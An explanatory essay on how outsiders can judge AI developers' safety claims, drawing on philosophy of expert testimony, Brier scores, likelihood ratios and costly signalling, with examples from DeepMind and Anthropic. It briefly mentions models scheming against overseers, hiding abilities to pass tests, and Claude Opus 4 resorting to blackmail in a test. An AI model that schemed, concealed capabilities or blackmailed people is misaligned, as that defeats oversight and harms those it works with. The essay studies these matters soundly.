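# Trustworthiness and credibility in judging AI developers' safety claims

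## Being trustworthy and being believed are different properties

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly make safety claims. These are public statements about what a model can and cannot do, how well its safeguards hold, how dangerous a new model might be, what went wrong in an incident, and what the company will do to limit harm. Most people who hear these claims cannot test them, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

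An AI developer's trustworthiness on a subject is the degree to which its claims deserve belief because it is competent, honest and careful about that subject. Its credibility is the degree to which an audience tends to believe it, whether or not it deserves that. Philosophers drew this distinction for scientists and other experts long before the question arose for AI companies. People still disagree about how outsiders should judge a developer. Some would rely on indirect signs such as its track record, some would discount claims that benefit it, some want outside verification in place of trust, and some ask first whether its interests match the public's.

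Google DeepMind has made a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) which concludes that a model is unable to scheme, meaning that it cannot pursue its own goals while hiding them from the people who oversee it. Whether an outsider should believe this depends on what DeepMind tested and how well. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs in order to decide: the claims and the arguments that connect them, the remaining doubts, a model of the system and the environment it will run in, and the developer's reasons for thinking that its evaluations carry over to real use. But people may accept the claim because Google is a famous company, or dismiss it because Google sells the model, without learning anything about whether the model can scheme.

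### A reason to believe what one cannot check

Anyone outside DeepMind who accepts its claim does so without having the evidence. John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that accepting a claim this way can still be rational. His principle is that if a hearer has good reasons to believe that a speaker has good reasons to believe something, then the hearer has good reasons to believe it too.

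Hardwig's layperson has not done the inquiry herself and may lack the ability to do it. She cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still counts her belief as rational. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society came to know more. A person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested opinions.

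Hardwig admits that a hearer's reasons for believing an expert are odd. They are evidence about the speaker, and learning that the expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. A chain of deference also has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. For the claim about scheming, a newspaper reader might rely on a journalist, who relies on an outside researcher, who relies on the staff who ran the tests. If the tests were poor, no other link in the chain makes up for it.

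Kristina Rolin's chapter *Trust in Science* (2020) summarises a later paper by Hardwig, from 1991, which argues that a speaker worth deferring to is honest, competent in the field, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. These character traits are hard to apply to a company, and Rolin notes that some philosophers prefer to speak of "reliance" where the other party is an organisation. A rival account is based on incentives instead of character: scientists behave reliably because fraud would seriously harm their own interests. Rolin reports three objections to relying on incentives alone. Hardwig replied that no institution is "people-proof". The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argued that scientists must decide how much uncertainty is acceptable before they accept a hypothesis, which is a moral judgment about the consequences of error, so a hearer has to trust their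 values too. Karen Frost-Arnold, also a philosopher, pointed out that the incentive account assumes that somebody always detects and punishes bad conduct, which is far from true in science. Rolin concludes that the two accounts supplement each other. Judging a developer therefore means looking at both how carefully its staff work and what happens to the company if it misleads people.

Hardwig knew that his principle does not tell laypeople how to identify the real experts. They can catch only the more obvious quacks, and if they ask other experts for a ranking, they must decide whether to trust those experts too. Hardwig called the task "often excruciating" and treated it as a question that logically comes after his argument, but it is most of the difficulty for anyone judging AI developers.

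### Where credibility and trustworthiness part

Rolin's earlier article *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002) objects that Hardwig's account overlooks the possibility that credibility "does not reliably reflect trustworthiness", and that it undervalues the part communities play in guaranteeing that testimony is sound. The objection casts doubt on how often the "if" half of Hardwig's conditional holds, not on the conditional itself. Hearers judge speakers by their titles, positions, reputation and manner. If those markers are skewed, a hearer can follow the principle faithfully and still defer to the wrong people. Rolin's later chapter describes both untrustworthy people who receive credibility and trustworthy people who do not.

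Matthew Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, calls an authority credible when it is "likely to be believed" and trustworthy when its claims "should be given credence". Bennett wrote about public health advice during the COVID-19 pandemic, and his main subject is a more demanding attitude, trust in recommendations. But he starts from the premise that a society should want trust in the trustworthy, which is only accidentally connected with credibility.

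The philosopher Miranda Fricker names the two kinds of error. In *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), she writes that a hearer must match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. Fricker focuses on how prejudice disturbs that match. A speaker has a credibility excess if prejudice gives him more credibility than he would otherwise get, and a credibility deficit if it gives him less. Prejudice usually just raises or lowers the hearer's estimate a little, but occasionally it moves the estimate across the threshold for belief, so that the hearer misses a piece of knowledge.

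Fricker reserves the word "injustice" for credibility deficits that come from prejudice. Other deficits are mistakes, and in one of her examples a hearer gives a speaker too little credit only because of a false belief about his expertise or motives. Someone who mistakes a developer's warning for marketing makes the same kind of error. They do the developer no injustice in Fricker's sense, but they still ignore the warning.

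Too much credibility can also do harm, even to the speaker. Fricker imagines a professor who asks a junior colleague for criticism of a draft and gets only admiration. A developer whose reviewers admire it too much likewise loses useful criticism. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) goes further than Fricker and argues that credibility can be a finite good, so that excesses as well as deficits can wrong people. For example, when a company and a critic contradict each other about whether a safeguard works, believing the company more means believing the critic less.

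Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | The audience believes the developer | The audience does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is trustworthy on the matter** | Well-placed trust: people heed a sound warning or rely on a safeguard that works | Credibility deficit: people ignore a sound warning or avoid a model that is safe to use |
| **The developer is not trustworthy on the matter** | Credibility excess: people rely on a safeguard that nobody tested properly | Well-placed distrust: people look for other evidence before they act |

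Examples from outside AI show both kinds of mismatch between being trustworthy and being believed. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to sink Brent Spar, a disused North Sea installation. Environmental groups objected, academics backed them, and Shell gave way and cut the structure up on land. Later analysis, which all sides accepted, showed that disposal at sea would have done less environmental harm. Being right once does not make a speaker trustworthy, but the public's disbelief was no guide to the facts. Untrustworthy speakers can also be believed. The philosopher Tyler Porter starts from an empirical model in which people judge trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity, and shows how a manipulator can appear to have each. Respect for expertise does not protect people either. *Misplaced trust in expertise* argues that many people who repeat debunked claims about COVID-19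 vaccines do defer to experts, but to the wrong ones, though it relies on its authors' own experience for how common this is.

Petr Spelda and Vit Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, find a similar gap in AI. They argue that safety claims about large language models became acceptable because of the practices that companies built around alignment training and red teaming (paying or inviting people to attack a model to find its faults). The tools themselves fall short of the guarantees that people want from them. If that is right, people have accepted these claims more readily because they could see that testing was being done than the test results could support.

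The distinction between trust and trustworthiness also applies to AI systems. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines trust as a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties of the system that justify relying on it. A company and its model can differ in trustworthiness. For example, a trustworthy developer may accurately report that its model is not safe to rely on.

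### Does being an expert require being trusted?

Not everyone accepts that the two properties are separate. A 2025 exchange on the question in the journal *Diametros* began from a real disagreement over COVID-19 vaccination for children. In September 2021 American health officials were recommending it for healthy children aged 12 to 15, but the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to do so, citing uncertainty about the harms. Within days the British government authorised it anyway, partly because children would otherwise miss school.

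Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik (2023) conclude from such cases, in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, that expertise on matters of public interest is partly a relationship, in that nobody can be that kind of expert "without being trusted as an expert". They argue that laypeople cannot apply the rival definition of experts, as people who are more likely to hold true beliefs, without already knowing the truth, in which case they would have little need of experts. In practice, people first decide who is an expert and then accept claims on that basis. Giubilini and colleagues therefore define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field, and they advise experts to earn that trust by being open about uncertainty, disagreement and values.

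The bioethicist Jamie Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that this confuses whether people trust someone with whether they should. Taken literally, the definition makes it impossible for the public to distrust an expert, since anyone the public distrusts is no longer one, and there would be nothing to regret in the loss. It also gives no good answer to how many people have to trust someone before he becomes an expert, or whether creationists and evolutionary biologists both have authority if large groups trust them equally. Watson points out that Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom no one believed, "was no less correct for not being believed". He compares an expert to whichever of two people has the better view of a scene, and so is better placed to say what is there even if nobody agrees.

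Watson offers three objections. First, he argues that a consensus independent experts reach through years of study and mutual criticism is more than majority rule, so objective accounts of expertise survive the attack on them. Second, he accepts that trust is essential to expertise, but he means trust among experts, who cannot check every detail of each other's work. In his view, public approval adds nothing to what people ought to believe. Even if readers today found the old writers who blamed disease on bad air more humble and transparent than the founders of germ theory, they should still accept germ theory. Third, he argues that openness often fails to produce trust, and that people can fake any sign of trustworthiness, including openness.

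The disagreement is partly about words. Giubilini and colleagues say that "authority", as they use the term, often depends on perceived accuracy, and like Watson they distinguish being credible from being trustworthy. But Watson has the stronger argument on the point that matters for safety claims. If authority simply is being trusted, we can't describe an expert whom people ought to have believed but didn't. Watson does grant the other side a practical point, that Cassandra's neighbours were not to blame if they had no reason to think her reliable. A developer that is right about a danger therefore has reason to care whether other people can tell that it is right.

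### What developers claim, and how the claims can fail

A developer may be trustworthy on one matter and not on another, much as Bennett would trust a classicist on Greek etymology but not on bicycle repair. It helps to sort safety claims into roughly five kinds, according to what would make them false.

Capability claims, such as the claim that a model is unable to scheme, state what a model can or cannot do. Claims of inability are fragile because a model may fail a test only because the test is weak. The evaluators may not have drawn out what the model can do, or the tasks may differ too much from real use. Scheming adds another worry, since a model that could scheme might also hide the ability.

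A safeguard claim is a claim that some protection works, such as that a filter blocks dangerous requests or that thieves cannot copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer can test every attack it has thought of, report the results honestly, and still turn out to be wrong when someone finds a new one. The claim can also be true in one setting and false in another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that DeepMind's scheming case could assume oversight mechanisms inside DeepMind, but a firm that builds its own product on the model may have nothing comparable.

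A danger warning is a claim that a model could cause serious harm. It is false if an ability that looks alarming in a test matters little in the real world, where attackers face other obstacles and defenders respond. These warnings are unusually hard to check afterwards, because if the company restricts the model and no harm follows, either the warning was mistaken or the restriction worked. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model concerned a warning of this kind.

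Incident reports describe what happened, why, and how far the damage spread. Because they concern past events, someone could check them against existing records, some of which victims or other companies may hold. The most common failure is probably omission. A report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an earlier incident or the decision that led to this one.

In a commitment, a company says what it will do, for instance that it will not release a model above some level of risk without certain protections. The hearer needs what Bennett calls practical trust, which means staking something on another's future action. A commitment fails if the company breaks it or, less visibly, rewrites it before it falls due. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure undisclosed changes of this sort in developers' safety frameworks. A company can also make a promise sincerely and later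 abandon it under pressure, so honesty at the time of speaking guarantees less for a commitment than for an incident report.

### Believed by whom?

Credibility always depends on both the speaker and the audience. Members of the public rely on developers the most, and usually hear their claims second-hand. Bennett points out that a person who reads about an expert in a newspaper needs reason to trust the journalists as well as the expert. Journalists have to decide quickly whether to report a claim as fact, as a company's assertion or as hype, and many readers encounter the claim framed that way. Officials face the same uncertainty with more at stake, because they may write rules or plan defences based on what a developer tells them.

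Technical experts outside the company depend on it in a different way from the public. Rolin takes up a distinction between opaque dependence, where the hearer lacks the expertise to gather and analyse the evidence, and translucent dependence, where the hearer has the expertise but took no part in the work. A member of the public depends on DeepMind opaquely. An outside researcher with the right training depends on it translucently, because she could judge the evaluations if the company gave her the details.

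Customers who build products on a model need something more specific than general confidence in its maker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* compares them with manufacturers in other safety-critical industries, who buy components that come with a safety manual or a statement of the conditions under which the safety argument holds. It recommends that AI developers supply the equivalent, including an analysis of the model's reliability, so that customers can work out how a failure would affect the whole product.

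Audiences can also react in opposite ways to the same speaker. Watson relays a finding that consumers in Britain estimated the safety of a genetically modified food more or less reasonably when they simply heard about it, but their confidence fell sharply when they heard that the British government was satisfied with it.

### Scoring an audience's beliefs

If the aim is for people to trust trustworthy developers, a rise or fall in overall trust shows little about whether it has been met. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for deep outside checks on the leading companies, calls this aim "well-calibrated trust". It holds that transparency alone cannot produce such trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Two measures make this aim more precise. Calibration is how closely an audience's confidence in claims matches how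 often they prove true, so about 70% of the claims it believes with 70% confidence should turn out true. Discernment is how much more an audience believes true claims than false ones, regardless of how much it believes overall.

To see how being trustworthy differs from being believed, suppose a developer makes ten safety claims and seven prove true. The Brier score is a standard way to grade the audience's beliefs about those claims. It is the average squared difference between the probability the audience gave each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

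| Audience | Belief in each of the seven true claims | Belief in each of the three false claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall record | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Tells the claims apart | 90% | 20% | 0.019 |
| Distrusts everything | 20% | 20% | 0.46 |
| Trusts everything | 90% | 90% | 0.25 |

The first audience's beliefs are off by 0.3 on each true claim and 0.7 on each false one, so its score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10, or 0.21. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discernment. The second audience is slightly miscalibrated, since the claims it believed at 90% were all true and those it believed at 20% were all false, but its score is less than a tenth of the first audience's.

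The score's three parts explain why. The score is the calibration error, minus a credit for sorting the claims into groups that differ in how often they prove true, plus a fixed amount for how mixed the claims were to begin with (0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21). The first audience has no calibration error and gets no credit. The second has a calibration error of 0.019 and gets the full credit of 0.21, which cancels the fixed amount. The distrustful audience has a calibration error of 0.25, the square of the gap between 20% and 70%, and gets no credit. A campaign that raised this audience's trust in every claim to 70% would lower the score from 0.46 to 0.21, and no further change in the general level of trust could lower it more.

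Opinion polls that measure only how much people trust the company can miss the difference between the discerning and undiscerning audiences. Across the ten claims, average belief in the developer is 69% for the discerning audience and 70% for the undiscerning one.

Blanket trust beats blanket distrust in this example only because most of the claims were true. Had three of the ten been true, the audience that believes everything at 20% would have scored 0.22, and the one that believes everything at 90% would have scored 0.57. An outsider seldom knows whether most of a given developer's claims are true. The Brier score also treats all errors of the same size alike, which is a simplification for safety claims. Believing that a safeguard works when it does not can do far more harm than doubting one that does, while for a warning of danger, disbelief may well be the more harmful mistake.

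## The view that outsiders can judge developers by indirect signs

People who cannot check a claim themselves can sometimes judge whether the person making it is reliable. When two eyewitnesses contradict each other, for example, jurors who did not see the crime can learn whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether laypeople can judge scientists and other specialists in a similar way. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind, but Goldman replied that a layperson may have reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than a rival's.

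Someone who cannot test an AI model can look at how its developer argues, who agrees with it, what it stands to gain, how its earlier claims turned out, and what it has given up to keep its word. These signs cannot establish whether a particular safeguard works. But people still have to decide what to believe, and someone who reads the signs well should make fewer mistakes than someone who believes or doubts every claim.

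### Why a sign counts as evidence

A sign supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the sign if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A hearer multiplies her earlier odds on the claim by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If she thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 1), a sign with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

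A statement that a company takes safety seriously has a ratio of about 1, because any company would publish one. Passing a safety test can also have a ratio close to 1. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this complaint in *nostalgebraist's shortform* about the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. According to the card, Anthropic runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and uses the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist infers that the company continues until enough tests pass and then releases that version, though the card does not state this. If so, the released model would pass whether or not it had the faults the tests are meant to detect. A pass would still be some evidence of safety if training that fixes a test result usually fixes the underlying fault too, but an outsider cannot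 tell how often that happens.

Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence. Three signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which raises the probability of a claim from 30% to 92%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent given whether the claim is true. A confident blog post, interview and system card may all come from the same few people, in which case they count for little more than one sign.

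### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. He lists five things she could use to decide which to trust: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, evidence of the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The novice can rarely evaluate the arguments themselves, because they rest on statements that only a specialist can check. Goldman calls these statements esoteric and those a novice can check exoteric. But the novice can watch how each side responds to the other. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side knows more. An outsider could follow a dispute between a developer and a researcher who claims to have broken its safeguards in this way. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide,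 since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing much, and a large AI company can afford good coaching. A critic who has not seen the company's internal evidence may also be unable to answer even a bad argument. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) observes that system cards now serve as the public account of a model's risks even when the most important evidence stays inside the company.

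Agreement from other experts counts only so far as those experts would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Let X stand for a developer asserting a claim and Y for a second expert agreeing with it. The likelihood ratio for the two together is

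P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)

If the second expert is just as likely to follow the developer when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence for the claim. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. This applies even to someone who agrees with the developer only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the developer is right or wrong.

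Consensus is therefore weak evidence when most of the experts on a model work for the company that built it. If the developer is three times as likely to make a safety claim when it is true as when it is false, its statement raises the claim's probability from 50% to 75%. If a hundred employees agree because they all read the same internal report, the probability stays at 75%. If an outside researcher agrees, and would do so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, her agreement triples the odds again and raises the probability to 90%. Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert can be independent enough to add evidence. She can bypass the first expert, for instance by running her own attacks on the model, or she can study his reasons and look for faults he never considered. Some employees do this too, and their agreement is stronger evidence than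 that of colleagues who only repeat what they read, but outsiders seldom know which employees they are. Outside experts can also lack full independence, since people in one field often take their views from the same few colleagues.

Degrees, prizes and job titles show that other experts judged someone to have mastered a field's methods. They help a reader tell an AI researcher from an impostor, but they are weaker evidence of expertise where the methods themselves are doubtful. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who criticized the mental health profession for having plenty of credentials but little scientific support for the expertise behind them. Tests for scheming are new and disputed, so a tester's doctorate does little to show that a model that passed them cannot scheme.

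An expert's interests are among the easiest things for a novice to discover. If one expert has a reason to mislead and her rival has none, Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should prefer the rival. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may partly have been choosing more promising drugs to study, but the gap is large. Evidence of this kind can lead a reader to prefer a disinterested critic to an AI developer, but it is much less useful for ranking developers, because they all gain when people believe them. Goldman adds that a whole research community can share a bias, for example by exaggerating its results to attract funding, and that novices will struggle to detect it.

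Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Although she lacks the expertise to judge an expert's answers when they are given, he argued that she can sometimes check them later. Few people today can work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that the novice does not. Some claims by AI developers become checkable in this way, such as a promise to publish a report by a certain date. Others may never become checkable, possibly including the warning that led Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model.

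### Anderson's criteria for laypeople

Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally know experts' track records. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about what novices can find out. She sets out criteria that anyone with a high-school education and web access could apply, and tries them on climate change. She requires a trustworthy speaker to be in a position to know, inclined to communicate honestly, and responsive to evidence and objections from others. The layperson then checks whether the speakers who meet these criteria agree.

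Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to researchers who publish regularly in the field, then those whose findings other experts build on, and finally the field's leaders. Many safety researchers at the large AI companies would rank near the top. But the higher ranks depend on peer-reviewed publication, and a developer usually describes a new model's dangers in a system card that no journal has reviewed. A company's public statements also don't automatically reflect its staff's expertise, because executives and press officers help write them.

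Anderson's signs of dishonesty are conflicts of interest, earlier dishonesty such as faked data, misleading use of evidence, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Every AI developer has a conflict of interest, so readers can't use that sign to distinguish between them. The way a company treats its critics is more revealing, because a reader can compare what a critic wrote with what the company said the critic wrote. Anderson also counts cherry-picked data against a speaker, but this is much harder to catch. If a company reports only the best of twenty test results, a reader can't tell unless someone publishes the other nineteen.

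Epistemic responsibility, in Anderson's sense, means being accountable to other people who study the question. Speakers evade it if they refuse without good reason to share data, hide their methods, or go to the press before making their case to experts. AI developers often announce a model on the same day that most outside experts first read about its tests. They sometimes have good reason to withhold details, because a full account of a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. Anderson's criterion allows for this, but outsiders have difficulty telling whether the secrecy is necessary or just convenient for the developer.

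She also describes "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads to modern whales, and the first speaker simply repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the speaker has not answered the palaeontologist. Suppose a developer says that its filter blocks requests for help with weapons, and a researcher publishes a method that gets past it. The developer has at least answered if it explains what went wrong, or why the method would not work in practice, but not if it just repeats its claim. This is probably the most useful of Anderson's signs for judging AI companies, because it requires no access to the model. However, Anderson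 says people can apply it only where they can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other, so it misses a company that nobody has challenged. A false answer can also have the right form, as she shows by having the sceptic reply that two of the whale's ancestors were reptiles.

Anderson's test of consensus worked well for climate change. A layperson who searched the web for "global warming" would soon find a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of the papers accepted or took for granted that humans were warming the climate, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. No comparable literature exists for a claim about a model that came out last week. By the time outside researchers have studied a model thoroughly, its developer may have replaced it. Consensus is more useful for general questions, such as whether filters of a certain type tend to fail, than for a company's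 claims about a new model.

### Admissions against interest

Courts and historians have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them, and the likelihood ratio explains why. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a new model's safeguards have a serious flaw. Suppose also that the company admits the flaw 40% of the time if it exists, and announces one 2% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because of a faulty test. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 2%, or 20. In 1,000 such cases, 300 models have the flaw, and the company admits it in 120 of them. The company also announces a flaw in 14 of the other 700. So 120 of the 134 admissions are correct, and the probability of a flaw after an admission is about 90%.

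In the same example, the company says nothing about 866 models, 180 of which have the flaw. Silence therefore lowers the probability of a flaw only from 30% to about 21%. When a company confesses less than half the time, its admissions are strong evidence of a problem, but its silence is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a company would announce a nonexistent problem only 2% of the time. A company has little reason to invent a broken safeguard, but it may have some reason to exaggerate how powerful its model is, since a frightening ability can impress customers and investors. If the rate were 20%, there would be 140 false announcements alongside the 120 true ones, and the probability that an announced problem was real would be only 46%. Outsiders should therefore ask whether a confession would hurt the company. Admitting that a filter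 failed usually would, while saying that a model is dangerously capable might or might not.

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model had resorted to blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) suggested that the attention this drew could make other companies less forthcoming about their own models, and noted that some were already publishing less. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card weeks after the model's release. If companies learn that disclosing flaws brings more criticism than staying silent, they will disclose less, and outsiders will learn even less from silence. With an admission rate of 10% instead of 40%, silence in the example above would leave the probability of a flaw at 28%, only slightly below its starting value.

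A developer's admission of a fault is evidence only of that fault. Even if the admission is true, the developer may be wrong about other faults, or may have admitted a small one so that readers will more easily accept its other claims.

### Promises that are expensive to break

Outsiders can't check a company's promise when it is made, because it concerns the future. People who study diplomacy have the same problem with governments, so they look for costly signals, which are actions that would be too expensive or risky for a government that didn't mean what it said. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or financial penalty if it backs down, and describes four ways of creating that penalty.

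| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost depending on what it does | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

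The political scientist Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested the same four signaling mechanisms in experiments. Each made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. The experiments measured the sender's credibility, not trustworthiness. A signal can separate careful companies from careless ones only if it costs more than a careless company would gain from being believed, but less than a careful company would gain.

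Delaying a release can meet that condition. Anthropic had an early version of its Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release Claude until March 2023. *Decoding Intentions* treats this as a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid encouraging other companies to cut corners. NDTV reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account on a podcast, saying that an early release could have set off a race and that the company lost its lead in the market by waiting. The episode is decent evidence about Anthropic's priorities at that time. But companies also delay products that are unfinished or too expensive to run, and only Anthropic knows how much those reasons mattered. CSET also cautions that companies and governments may see the costs of a signal differently, so officials may overestimate what a delay cost the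 company.

*Decoding Intentions* was more critical of OpenAI's signals. It found that researchers had received the GPT-4 system card well, but that the launch of ChatGPT four months before GPT-4 had overshadowed the card as a sign of the company's commitment to safety. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board when it was published. Axios (2023) listed the brief among the sources of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board removed and then reinstated. Goldman's and Anderson's tests also apply to Toner. Her praise for a competitor carries some extra weight because it went against OpenAI's interests, but she might have had other motives if she was already unhappy with the management.

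Toner also welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. But the difference matters to an outsider trying to predict whether a company will pause again. A pause that the company could hardly have avoided is much weaker evidence than one it chose freely, because a careless company in the same position would have paused too.

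Commitments are the easiest of these signals to send, and they constrain a company only if someone notices when it breaks them and penalizes it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each level. It promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in May 2025 the company treated Claude Opus 4 as a level-three model although its updated policy did not publicly define level four. Anthropic said that it had ruled out the need for level-four protections, which addresses the concern about this model but does not keep the promise as written. Outsiders could notice the gap only because the promise was public and specific. By contrast, commenters on *Anthropic AI made the right call* disagreed about whether the company had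 broken its word by releasing Claude 3 Opus. The supposed promise, not to "meaningfully advance the frontier", came from private conversations, and people disputed both what Anthropic had said and whether the new model counted as an advance.

Precise criteria make a promise harder to evade. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades companies on pledges they made to the American government. It does not count general good practice in cloud security as protection of a model's weights; the access controls must be specific to the weights. With a rule like that, an outsider can judge whether a company kept its promise without knowing much about security, provided the company discloses what it does.

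### When companies learn which signs to send

All of these signs become less useful once companies know that audiences look for them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics (2023)* examines how hard it is to send a signal without performing the action it stands for, and how the signal's meaning shifts when people have an incentive to abuse it. As an invented example, suppose 60% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones publish a detailed system card. A reader who thought a company was 50% likely to be careful should become 86% confident after seeing its card. If customers then start asking for system cards, and 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish them, the same card should raise the reader's confidence only to 54%.

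Goldman was aware of the problem, and takes from the legal scholar Scott Brewer the point that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy when a convincing manner is profitable. The best reply in his work is that some signs are much harder to fake than others. A charlatan can imitate confidence more easily than a long series of correct answers to questions with thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient. Agreement from an independent person is also hard to fake, because the company does not control what that person finds. Anderson's criteria are somewhat protected too, because they concern how a speaker behaves when other people object, and a company cannot choose every objection it will have to answer.

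The absence of a sign can also be informative when almost everyone sends it. In the example, once cards are common, 5% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones fail to publish one. A reader who initially gave a company a 50% chance of being careful should lower that to 20% if it has no card. This is a reason to take notice when a company releases a major model with no card or a late one, even if cards have become routine.

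These replies only partly answer the objections, because the signs that are hardest to fake are also rare or slow to develop. A track record takes years to build, and a new company has none. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that developers, governments and competitors would all gain if a company could credibly show that its systems are not a significant danger to third parties. He calls finding ways to do this an urgent priority, which would make little sense if the existing signs were good enough.

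### Whether a novice can read the signs

Reading these signs can itself take expertise. To judge whether Anthropic kept its promise about level four, a reader has to find two versions of a technical policy and understand what a "definition" would involve. She also has to know who funds research in the field to judge whether an outside reviewer is independent. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that novices should not try to settle a technical dispute themselves, because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage. But it doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably give novices a better-justified judgment, and it proposes giving up the problem as Goldman framed it.

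Goldman replied that if novices can verify even a few experts by track record, they can ask those experts about others and give some credit to the people those experts trained. He called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed" and did not claim that this always works. In AI, outsiders have few such experts to start from, because the people with the best records of building models mostly work for the developers, and being good at building a model does not make someone good at judging its dangers.

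Anderson answers with a demonstration on climate change, taking her information from the first few results of a web search and the pages they linked to. She argues that most people are able to judge experts, but that partisan social networks, irresponsible media and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values kept many Americans from using such information. Her approach works best for developers' commitments and incidents, where a journalist can lay two documents side by side and any reader can see the difference, and poorly for a claim that a new model cannot scheme, because the field has no consensus to look up. Anderson advises laypeople in that position to suspend judgment until experts agree. A newspaper reader can do so, but an official may have to decide this month whether to let a hospital rely on the model.

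## The view that developers' claims should be discounted until checked

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and said that only selected partners could use it, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". The computer scientist Cal Newport instead argued, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, felt that Anthropic had played the public to some degree, but also that the episode showed a need for better regulation.

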